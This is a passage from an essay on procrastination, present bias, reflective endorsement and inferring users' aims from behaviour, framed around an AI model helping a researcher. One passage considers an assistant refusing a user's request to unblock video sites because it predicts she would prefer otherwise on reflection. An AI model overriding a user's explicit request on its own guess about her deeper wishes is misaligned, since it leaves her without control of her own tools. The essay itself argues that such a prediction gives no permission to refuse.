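People also put tasks off to avoid unpleasant feelings. *The ABC of academic procrastination* cites a meta-analysis in which task unpleasantness correlated at 0.40 with procrastination, and notes that boredom, frustration and resentment are the feelings most closely tied to it. On this view, delay is a quick way to feel better. *Teacher Procrastination, Emotions, and Stress* describes research in which students who learned to tolerate and change negative feelings later procrastinated less.

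This explanation overlaps with present bias, since dread of the second reviewer's comments could make up much of the 6 units of unpleasantness the researcher faces in writing at eight o'clock. But it suggests a different remedy, which is for the assistant to sort the comments and put an easy one first. That might lower the unpleasantness to 4. Writing would then be worth ½ × 10 − 4 = 1, and she would start without needing a forecast or a commitment.

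Some people delay on purpose because they expect to work better under pressure. Jagga, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2021), in *Modeling procrastination as rational metareasoning about task effort*, argue that this can be rational when a task is full of choices that the person has little basis for making. In their simulations, doubling the time spent on such choices cut the error rate only from 40% to 35%, while 25% more time cut errors by more than half when the evidence was strong. It makes sense to put off a task full of poorly informed choices until a deadline forces quick decisions. They add that simple discounting doesn't explain why procrastinators feel guilty and anxious, or why the same person delays a tax return but not a hobby.

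In a test of the idea, 36 students searched grids for a hidden prize and then rated how likely they would be to put off such a task. Their ratings were higher when the clues about where to look next were weak, while the size of the grid mattered much less. Nobody actually delayed anything, so the experiment shows only what students expect of themselves. The model also predicts that people who start late will do worse work, so delay can be rational without improving the result. *Past Negative Consequences of Unnecessary Delay as a Marker of Procrastination* warns that procrastinators may rationalise a delay to make it seem reasonable at the time, so a person's claim that she works best under pressure is weak evidence that she does.

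### Telling the causes apart

A record of when someone worked is rarely enough to show why they worked late. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, followed students who had a semester to complete seven hours of research participation. They found that students who discounted future rewards more steeply tended to work later. Present bias could explain this, but so could ordinary impatience, in which a student plans from the start to work late and sticks to the plan.

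In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) reanalysed data from 173 of the students and simulated several possible causes of delay. Consistent discounting of a distant reward, repeated changes of mind, and waiting for an interesting study to come up could each produce a rush at the deadline. To tell these causes apart, they propose paying students as soon as they finish, which should remove delays that come from discounting a distant reward, and making every study equally boring, which should remove any reason to wait for a better one.

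An assistant can look for clues beyond the time the researcher opens the draft, though it can't run a controlled experiment on how she spends her evening.

| Reason for delay | What would point to it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias she doesn't foresee | she expects to write, has the time and doesn't | a forecast of her own delay |
| Present bias she foresees | she expects to watch videos and wishes she wouldn't | a commitment, offered in the morning |
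| Over-optimism about time | her work overruns or other duties intervene | a record of how long past revisions took |
| Unpleasant feelings | she delays harsh reviews but not other writing | an easier or less painful start |
| Deliberate delay | she names a late start, keeps to it and is content afterwards | no interruption before then |

A person can put things off for more than one reason, as did a fifth of the people Breig and colleagues classified. Refusing a deadline doesn't prove that someone is naive about their present bias, and *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) notes that counting only people who set their own deadlines will miss some who know about their bias.

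A wrong diagnosis can leave the researcher worse off than no help. If she has underestimated the work, blocking her videos won't make it fit into five evenings, and she may not find out until the fourth. If she is avoiding the second reviewer's comments, a warning that she will probably miss the deadline gives her one more unpleasant thing to avoid. If she is waiting for a co-author's analysis before rewriting the results, an assistant that pushes her to start tonight will have her write a section she then has to throw away.

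## What it means to endorse something on reflection

The mathematics of discounting can't show that the researcher's morning wish to write should outrank her wish at eight to watch videos. Calling the draft her endorsed preference justifies that ranking only with an explanation of what counts as reflection, when she does it, and why it should take priority.

Philosophers have worked on these questions for decades, often for other purposes, such as explaining free will or what makes something good for a person.

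### Wanting to want something

People have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls a desire to do something, such as watching videos, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting to act on the craving. Usually, though, people want a particular desire to determine what they do. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and one of his examples is a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what motivates him to act.

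Frankfurt compares three drug addicts who all take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and struggles against it. The "wanton" addict has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. A log of their actions would be the same for all three. The researcher is most like the unwilling addict, although she can resist videos on some evenings. Frankfurt would say she identifies with her desire to write because it is the one she wants to act on.

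Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a higher-order desire should have any special authority. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so invoking it only adds another competing desire. If it needs backing from a third-order desire, that one needs backing too. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and thought that a decisive commitment ends it, because someone who wants without reservation to be moved by her work leaves no further question open. Watson replies that this is arbitrary, since the person has merely refused to keep asking.

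As Scanlon notes, Frankfurt returned to higher-order attitudes in later articles. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compares committing oneself to a desire with checking a sum. A person could always check again, but if she is confident of the answer, stopping isn't arbitrary. This is a good reply, but it changes the theory. A desire's authority now comes from how well the person has checked it, and it hardly matters whether the desire is first-order or second-order.

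Watson's own account separates desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and aims she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make for a good life. Watson thinks people mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and seldom which of their desires they would like to have. On this view, the researcher wants to be moved by her desire to write because she thinks the paper is worth finishing.

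Watson describes two complications that matter for an assistant. First, some desires affect a person's judgement while they last. At eleven at night, watching one more video may seem sensible to her, though she would disagree earlier that evening or the next morning. Second, a person can feel guilty about something because of how she grew up, without judging it to be wrong. The consultant who reopens her laptop at nine every night may feel that she ought to be working, but this feeling may be no closer to her values than the researcher's urge to watch videos is to hers.

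Watson's view leaves room for pleasure. He points out that we value eating partly because we enjoy it, and that we would count it as a loss if we stopped getting hungry. A person can value an evening of videos in the same way.

He also admits that the idea that most people have a coherent plan for their lives is something of a fiction. A calm and honest person can still have her facts wrong. If the researcher believes the second reviewer wants a new introduction when he wants a new analysis, she will calmly choose to spend the evening on the wrong task.

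### Wanting with the facts in view

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts, with nobody praising or blaming her for what she wants. He expected desires to fade if they rested on false beliefs or had been exaggerated by early deprivation. If the consultant works every night because her parents were always short of money, she might stop wanting to once she had fully taken in how much money she has.

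This test has a flaw, because being well informed changes what a person needs. Suppose only one of the researcher's co-authors can tell her whether the new analysis is feasible. A fully informed version of the researcher would already know, so she wouldn't want to open the chat and ask, even though asking is the best thing the real researcher could do tonight. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy.

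Railton's article *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids it by turning the informed person into an adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage. An actual person, A, becomes A+ when he is given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of himself and his circumstances. A+ then considers what he would want his ordinary self to want if he were in A's actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His better-informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

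Such an adviser takes the person's weaknesses into account. The fully informed researcher might be able to start with the harshest comment and work straight through. But she knows that the actual researcher dreads the second reviewer, so she would want her to begin with the typos the first reviewer found.

Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, asks the more general question of what it is for anything to be a value. He answers that values are exactly those things that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He notes that this leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, among other things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he follows Frankfurt in treating valuing as desiring to desire, and his ideal condition is "full imaginative acquaintance", which roughly means picturing vividly what it would be like to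 have the thing.

Nobody can come close to meeting Railton's condition, but a real person can partly meet Lewis's. The researcher can picture both Friday night with the revisions submitted and her third hour of reformatting references.

Views like these are usually stronger than an assistant needs. As *On the limits of idealized values* stresses, they hold that a person's idealised attitudes *make* something valuable for her, rather than just indicating that it is. An assistant's designers don't have to decide whether this is true. Someone who thinks that certain lives are better than others, whatever anyone wants, can still accept that a person's own informed reflection is usually the best evidence of what is good for her.

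### Could one adviser judge every life?

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) asks how Railton's adviser could come to know all the lives open to a person. Reading about them isn't enough, because some experiences can't be conveyed in words. Living through them one after another doesn't work either, because each life would change how the next one felt. For example, part of growing up in a closed religious community is not knowing the alternatives, and someone who has already lived forty other lives can't experience that.

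The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end. But there is no reason to think anyone could take in so many memories at once and weigh them fairly. Sobel also worries that so perfect an adviser might see the limited life of her ordinary self as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

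In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) argues that character affects which facts a person can appreciate. A shy person and a gregarious one learn different things from the same party. To appreciate every possible life, the adviser would need traits that can't exist together in one person. Whatever character she ended up with would then shape her advice. If she has changed enough, she is no longer the person she is advising, and it is unclear why the actual person should care what the adviser wants for her.

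Railton can reply that the adviser gives advice for A's circumstances, which include A's tastes. That helps, but the adviser still has to care about those tastes, and whether she does depends on her own character. Lewis, by contrast, thinks it may be impossible to imagine several different values properly at once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so his account doesn't need one mind that has taken in everything. But then there may be no point of view from which to rank, say, a life of solitude against a life of company.

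These objections matter much less when the researcher is deciding how to spend her evening. She has written papers and watched videos, so she knows what both are like, and ten minutes of thinking about them won't make her a different person. The objections matter more the less an option resembles anything she has experienced. If she is wondering whether to have a child or leave her religion, an assistant has very little basis for predicting what she would endorse.

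### Sunday, eight o'clock and a year later

None of these accounts specifies when a person reflects, and her answer may depend on the timing. The researcher might answer differently when making a plan on Sunday, when facing the videos at eight on Wednesday, and when looking back on the week a year later.

On Sunday neither present bias nor temptation distorts her judgement, but she doesn't know what Wednesday will be like. She may forget that she teaches until seven that day, or she may get a headache.

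On Wednesday at eight she knows about the headache, but she also badly wants to watch videos, and that desire may be colouring her judgement. An assistant that always followed her Sunday judgement would ignore the headache along with the temptation. Watson's point about colouring suggests separating the two by asking whether she would accept the same reason when she didn't feel the desire. On Sunday she would agree that a bad headache is a good reason to stop work, but not that a new video is.

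A year later she knows how things turned out, which helps a lot in judging her choice, but the outcome is partly luck. If the editor happened to extend the deadline on Thursday, she may look back fondly on a lazy Wednesday, even though skipping the draft was a bad bet when she made it. She also may not care about the same things after a year, or ten.

Parfit explores this kind of change in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argues that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connectedness, the links of memory, intention and character between a person at different times, and that these links come in degrees. In his best-known case, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates. He plans to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and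 he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she owes her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it.

No general rule favors the earlier self or the later one. That story seems to support the earlier self, but another of Parfit's cases supports the later one. Someone who longed to be a poet when he was young, but no longer wants to be one, hardly seems to have a reason to write poems now for the sake of his younger self.

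Over five days, the question barely arises, because the researcher on Sunday is as closely connected to herself on Friday as anyone ever is. If her judgements on the two days differ, it is because she was better informed or less tempted on one of them, so judging under better conditions can settle the disagreement. Over twenty years, she may disagree with her earlier self because she has changed as a person, even though neither judgement was made under better conditions.

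Pettigrew discusses the long-term case in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). In his opening example, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and as a conservation officer. She values both conformity and self-direction, but she knows that people's values tend to shift towards those their job rewards, so she will probably come to prefer the values that go with whichever job she takes. Pettigrew treats her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group and recommends that she choose by a weighted average of what they value.

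Suppose a user has a job offer abroad. She currently rates staying at 6 and moving at 5. If she moves, she will come to love it and rate it 9. If she stays, she will settle in further and rate that 8. Either way, she will think she made the right choice. An assistant that maximised her later satisfaction would recommend moving, while one that went by what she wants now would recommend staying. If it gave her present and later ratings equal weight, the options would tie, with (5 + 9)/2 = 7 for moving and (6 + 8)/2 = 7 for staying. Any change in the weights would break the tie, and so could any difference in what a 9 means to one self and to another.

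If this user tells her assistant a year later that she is glad she moved, she gives it no evidence that moving was the better choice, because she would have been just as pleased about staying. The researcher, however, will later favour writing the draft whatever she does now, since she will be glad if she wrote it and will wish she had if she watched videos instead. An assistant should therefore ask what the user would think in a year both if she took the suggestion and if she didn't. If the two answers conflict, it can only tell her that she will probably be happy with either choice and leave the decision to her.

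### A criterion built from choices

Economists have tried to judge people's welfare by their own choices rather than by what they would endorse on reflection. Thoma (2020) observes that one attraction of this approach is its humility about what is in other people's interests. But behavioural economists have found that people choose differently when seemingly irrelevant details change.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel judge what is better for a person by her choices, but take account of the conditions in which she makes them, such as the time of day or which option is the default. Roughly, option A is better for her than option B if she never chooses B, under any conditions, when A is available. If her choices conflict, the criterion gives no ranking. An analyst can exclude a choice only with evidence that the person misunderstood her options when she made it.

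In the earlier example, writing brings the researcher a later benefit of 10, and β is ½. In the morning she would commit herself to writing if the effort were below 10, but at eight she would write only if it were below 5. The criterion therefore ranks the draft above the videos when the effort is below 5, and the videos above the draft when it is above 10. Between 5 and 10 her choices conflict, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. Her actual effort is 6. The criterion is cautious and hard to argue with, but it can't rank the options in exactly the cases where she procrastinates. An analyst can't easily discard the evening choice either, because at eight the researcher fully understands what the videos and the draft are.

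Other economists go further and try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification. They object that it pictures a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell of biases. Supporters of the approach assume this inner agent is rational but don't explain how its mind is supposed to work.

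Infante and colleagues give the example of a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a version of him with perfect information, attention and self-control, who still couldn't use these to work out which to prefer. If seeing the cake first makes him feel more like eating cake, he hasn't made a mistake that better reasoning would correct, and there may be no consistent preference underneath his choices to recover.

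The philosopher Daniel Hausman wrote a comment on the paper. The three economists replied in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), where they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality can ask which preferences would fit with the rest of what a person believes and wants, without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner inside her.

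That seems right, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. Cake and fruit might fit equally well with everything else the customer cares about. So the critics' charge is strong against anyone who assumes that every user has complete and consistent true preferences. It is weaker against the claim that this researcher, on this evening, would stand by choosing the draft, because she says so on different days and in different words, and she regrets the evenings when she does something else. An assistant should find out case by case whether a user has an endorsed preference, and expect that sometimes she has none.

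### Short-term preferences on reflection

Some AI alignment proposals rely on extensive reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. An AI that did this for one user would have to infer all the values she would hold after changes that nobody can observe, and it would face the problems that Sobel and Rosati describe.

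Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has a narrower target. He wants an AI system to satisfy its user's *short-term preferences on reflection*. "Short-term" preferences are about what the system should do next, given everything the user cares about, including her distant goals. "On reflection" means what she would think after considering the matter properly, which may differ from what she would say if asked now.

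The question becomes whether the researcher would, on reflection, want the assistant to open the draft at eight tonight. The assistant doesn't have to know whether she should stay in academia, or how much a career is worth compared with friendships. If she hasn't settled these questions, she presumably wouldn't want the assistant to settle them for her. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argues that such a system would also help its user stay informed, correct its mistakes and remain in control, because she wants these things from it in the short term.

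Asking the user directly isn't always enough, though it would be simpler. If her assistant leaves something important out of its summary of the reviews, she can't report the omission because she doesn't know about it. She would object if she found out, and a standard based on what she would endorse on reflection, with the full facts, counts that objection.

Reflecting on one action is much easier than reflecting on a life. It takes a few facts and a little time, and it leaves the user recognisably the same person. If the assistant misjudges whether she would endorse an action, she loses an evening and can correct it the next day. An error in a complete theory of her values would affect every suggestion based on it.

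A user's request can conflict with what she would endorse on reflection. If the researcher tells the assistant at nine to unblock the video sites, the assistant might predict that on reflection she would rather keep them blocked. But she might equally, on reflection, want an assistant that does as she tells it. So a prediction of what she would endorse doesn't by itself give the assistant permission to refuse.

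### A working definition

An assistant needs a standard that someone could apply to an ordinary evening. This one draws on the accounts above:

*A user endorses a suggestion if she, as she is now, would want the assistant to make it in her actual situation, after thinking it over calmly and without pressure, with the relevant facts in front of her, and if she would give the same answer on another day or to a differently worded question.*

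The person reflecting is the actual user, with her present character and commitments, rather than an improved version who has lived every possible life. Like Railton's adviser, though, she is choosing for a later self, who may be tired and tempted at eight o'clock.

The person makes the judgement close to the time of the action, but when the desire in question is not strongly influencing them. For the researcher, this could be six o'clock the same evening. If something new happens before eight, such as the headache, the judgement that counts is the one she would have made at six if she had known about it.

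The relevant facts are those that could change her answer and that she or the assistant could realistically obtain, such as how similar evenings have gone and how she is likely to feel after each option. They don't include what every other career would have been like.

Reflecting also takes only ten quiet minutes, with no video already playing and nobody trying to steer her. Asking her again on another day checks for cases like the cake and the fruit. If her answer changes with the wording of the question, she doesn't have an endorsed preference yet, and the assistant shouldn't act as though she does.

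By this standard, the researcher endorses the draft on most evenings, the lawyer endorses waiting, and the consultant, once she has seen how her past evenings went, endorses rest. The user with the job offer might say "stay" if asked what she would miss, and "move" if asked what she would regret never trying. Her assistant can help her compare the two cities, but she has no endorsed preference for it to act on.

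## What can be inferred from behaviour

An assistant mostly has a log of what the researcher did, and it can't observe what she would want after ten quiet minutes of thought. To infer her aims from the log, it needs an assumption about how people's aims lead to their actions. The aims it infers depend heavily on which assumption its designers choose.

### Reasoning back from actions

Planning turns aims into actions, as when a navigation app takes a destination and returns a route. Inverse planning infers aims from actions. If a car turns onto the airport road, a passer-by can guess that the driver is going to the airport, because a driver with that destination would probably take that road. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an aim given some actions is proportional to how likely the aim was beforehand, multiplied by how likely someone with that aim would be to act that way. Machine-learning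 researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning when the aims take the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation.

Most methods for inferring people's interests from their behaviour assume that people choose the best option apart from random slips. The probability that a person chooses an option is then proportional to e^(αU), where U is how good the option is for her and α is how reliably she picks the better option. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost never slips.

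The researcher opens videos on 70% of evenings and the draft on 20%, so the odds are 3.5 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25, so the method gives videos a value to her 1.25/α higher than the draft's and counts the evenings when she writes as the slips. The assistant would hold this mistaken conclusion tentatively after a week of data and with near certainty after a year.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model can predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, modelled people as having an impulsive and a deliberate system, and found that methods which assume a rational actor can lead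 to interventions that leave such people worse off.

### A model that allows for temptation

Evans and colleagues replace some of the random slips with systematic ones. Their simulated agents may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. Leaving false beliefs aside, an agent in situation s chooses action a with a probability given by

C(a; s, d) ∝ e^(α·EU(a; s, d))

EU is the expected utility of the action:

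EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

Here U(s, a) is the action's own payoff, d is how many steps ahead the agent imagines taking it, and k is how steeply the agent discounts later payoffs. The last term is the expected value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the agent expects to do there. The formula is recursive, so the agent adds up a plan's payoffs step by step, giving later ones less weight. When the agent acts, d is 0, so the immediate payoff counts in full.

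Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. A naive agent predicts it with C(s′, d + 1), as if it will still see the choice from today's distance when it reaches s′. A sophisticated agent predicts it with C(s′, 0), which is how it will choose then.

An observer who sees only the actions has to infer the agent's utilities, its beliefs, its type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), k and α all at once:

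P(utilities, beliefs, type, k, α | actions) ∝ P(actions | utilities, beliefs, type, k, α) × P(utilities, beliefs, type, k, α)

Evans and colleagues start with every value in a fixed range equally likely and compute the answer over a grid of values. They have to infer the unknowns together because different combinations can explain the same behaviour. For instance, the more the researcher cares about her paper, the stronger her present bias must be to explain the same number of evenings spent watching videos.

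### Donuts and vegetarian food

In one set of examples, agents walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical donut stores. Each place gives one payoff on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

Alice sets off along the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to a different donut store that was closer. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, since she set off for it, but not by enough to walk past the store.

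Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids this store, as a sophisticated agent would. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

In one example, an agent makes three trips, eating donuts on two and taking Beth's detour to the cafe on the other. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and attributes the detour to noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, so the one detour is slightly stronger evidence than the two visits to the donut store. The probability is higher if very noisy choices are assumed to be rarer.

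Evans and colleagues then compared the model with human judges. They told 120 people that the agent knew the area and showed them two earlier trips on which it had gone to the cafe. These people rated explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it highest. Another 71 people saw one of the two routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. Their top three kinds of explanation matched the model's, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points.

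The last result is compatible with an even split. More importantly, the agents are invented, so neither the model nor the judges could be right or wrong about what the agents wanted. Agreement with human judges is evidence that the model reasons about temptation roughly as people do, but Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard. The written explanations are a useful warning to an assistant that, without any background, temptation isn't the most likely reason for an odd choice. For example, the researcher might believe that her revisions are due next week.

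### One log, two researchers

Alice's route revealed her present bias, but a record of what the researcher opens at eight contains no comparable evidence. In the earlier example, writing is worth −6 to the researcher tonight and 10 later, and her β is ½. The table compares her with a colleague who has no present bias and cares half as much about the paper. For both, videos are worth 0 and α = 1.25.

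| | Prefers the draft but is present-biased | Prefers videos |
|---|---|---|
| Value of writing, at eight | ½ × 10 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Video evenings per writing evening | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Value of writing, that morning | ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Chance of choosing writing if she had to decide that morning | 92% | 22% |

The assistant could not tell these two people apart by observing their evenings, however many it saw, but it could by observing a few of their mornings. If it starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, seeing her bind herself one morning to write raises the probability of present bias to 81%. Seeing her do so again on a second, independent morning raises it to about 95%.

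Someone who finishes a task at the last minute may be procrastinating, but if the cost of doing the task varies from day to day, she may also have had a good reason to wait for an easy day. Suppose an analyst knows exactly how likely she is to finish on each day if she hasn't finished already, and this probability never falls as the deadline approaches. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack show that the analyst still can't learn anything about her present bias without assuming something about how the costs vary. For any value of the present-bias parameter β, some distribution of costs produces the same pattern, whether she is sophisticated or fully naive.

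In one example, where a parking fine is due in thirty days, a person with no present bias and a person with a β of 0.8 differ by less than half a percentage point in their chance of paying on any given day. A plausible guess about the costs can lead to a badly wrong estimate. In another example, an analyst who knows the average and spread of the payoffs but guesses the wrong shape for their distribution could estimate β at 0.57 for a person with no present bias.

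Adding deadlines barely helps to show whether someone who delays is present-biased. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) simulated a task with fines for missing deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60. They could still match an unbiased person's behaviour almost exactly with that of a biased person who had different costs of doing the task. They add that people may delay because they forget. Delay can even be a sign of patience, as in simulations by Chebolu and Dayan, where patient students waited for an interesting study while students who discounted the future took whatever was available.

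### Why a perfect log would not be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. Such an observer is a LongNAP that never makes a mistake. They model the person as a reward function R, which represents her aims, and a planner p, which turns those aims into behaviour and contains all her biases.

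Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. The researcher's log is therefore compatible with her loving the paper, hating it or caring only about something unrelated.

The natural reply is that most of these explanations are absurd and the assistant should choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would output an explanation, and find that this doesn't rescue the inference. Three bad explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

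- She has no aims and just behaves as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- At every moment she wants to avoid doing what she does, and she is perfectly perverse.

Any explanation of her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and these explanations contain almost nothing more. SleepWalk, which carries out whatever LongNAP forecasts, acts as though the second explanation were true.

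Reversing both the goal and the mistakes in an explanation also adds very little to its length. If a user keeps putting off a paper, she may want to finish it and be held back by present bias. An almost equally simple explanation is that she wants to miss the deadline and makes the opposite mistakes. This sounds far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which different motives and beliefs lead to the same action. A poker player who calls a man's bet with a strong hand may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and think, from his confidence, that she will lose.

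These results hold for any programming language in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the bad ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. The proven results alone show that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's aims from their opposite.

To infer preferences from behaviour, an observer has to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. In their model, Evans and colleagues assume that planning goes wrong only through discounting, false beliefs and noise, and that the undiscounted payoffs are what the agent really prefers. Someone who trusted the agent's judgement at the moment it stands outside the donut store could accept every number in the analysis and still conclude that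 it prefers donuts.

People work out one another's aims every day, so there is still reason to try inferring aims from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. A follow-up post, *Three anchorings*, proposes using the models people have of themselves and others, and cites how often they agree about who is being irrational as grounds for hope. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explores learning people's biases from data so that researchers don't have to specify each one. Methods like this still need a starting point, such as the assumption that people are nearly rational or a set of tasks in which their aims are already known.

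### When the bias is known

Even if the assistant knew exactly how the researcher discounts the future, it couldn't be sure what she wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) introduces the problem with someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. If she weights anything t steps away by 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person joins but then doesn't exercise, a sophisticated one never joins, and a resolute one joins and exercises because she sticks to her first plan.

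Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows the discounting, the type and the amount of noise, and sees the person's choice probabilities in every situation. They prove that two reward functions lead a naive or sophisticated person to behave identically exactly when, in each situation, they raise or lower the value of all her options by the same amount. (The value of an option includes what she expects to follow from it.)

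If the observer only wants to know a person's best plan at her own discount rate, this ambiguity is harmless when she discounts exponentially. It is not harmless for other people, because in almost any environment where every task eventually ends, for each reward function there is another that produces the same biased behaviour but a different best plan for someone who discounts consistently. The only exception is when the consistent discount rate matches the person's own discounting over the first step.

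The researcher's β is ½, and the assistant knows it. At eight, writing is worth −1 to her if it takes 6 units of effort and brings a later benefit of 10, but also if it takes 1 unit of effort and brings nothing. Without present bias, she should write in the first case (10 − 6 = 4) and leave the draft alone in the second (0 − 1 = −1). An assistant could therefore know her present bias exactly and still not know whether the paper is worth finishing.

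If she installs a video blocker in the morning, the second explanation becomes much less plausible. It would hold only if she enjoyed installing blockers. Rejecting that possibility is sensible, but requires an assumption about her aims. Economists often make such assumptions explicitly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an analysis of people reading serialised fiction, in which researchers set the value of quitting to zero. This assumption was enough to separate the value of the current episode from the value of being able to read on.

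### Signs of inner conflict

The most useful evidence is behaviour that would be strange if the researcher simply preferred videos. She might leave her phone in a drawer, or take the draft to a library with no internet connection. Like Beth's detour, these actions are stronger evidence the more trouble they take. The man who scrolls in bed until one in the morning gives similar evidence if he moves his charger to the kitchen.

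Blockers and self-imposed deadlines are evidence too. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2014) found that many students set themselves deadlines, and estimated that more than 40% were present-biased. They fitted a model to failed attempts as well as completed tasks, and an assistant could record failed attempts too. If the researcher opens the draft at ten to eight and closes it four minutes later, she probably meant to write, though she may have found that she didn't know how to answer the second reviewer.

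All these signs come from people who know their own weaknesses. For a naive person, the better evidence is a plan made in advance and then dropped for no new reason. If she blocks out eight to ten that evening in her calendar every morning, and every night watches videos instead, this is hard to explain as a preference for videos. The assistant learns nothing about present bias if she drops the plan once because she has a headache.

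A user's choice to start a session may carry different information from how long they stay. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to start a session but impulsively how long to continue. This fits someone who approves of twenty minutes of scrolling and regrets the third hour. The researcher's lapse is opening the videos at all, so the model doesn't fit that case.

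Regret is the most direct sign, for example if she messages a co-author that she has wasted another evening. But words need interpreting too. *What are biases, anyway* points out that inferring preferences from actions assumes the person is fully rational, while inferring them from statements assumes the statements are accurate. The lawyer who says that she ought to get started on the contract is only being polite. An assistant can trust regret more when the person then tries to avoid a repeat.

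Inverse planning can detect a conflict between what a person does and what she already wants, but it can't find a preference that she would form only by reflecting. A consultant who plans to work at nine, does so and has no regrets so far shows no such conflict. She would endorse rest only after looking back honestly over the year, which she hasn't done.

### Learning a bias while helping

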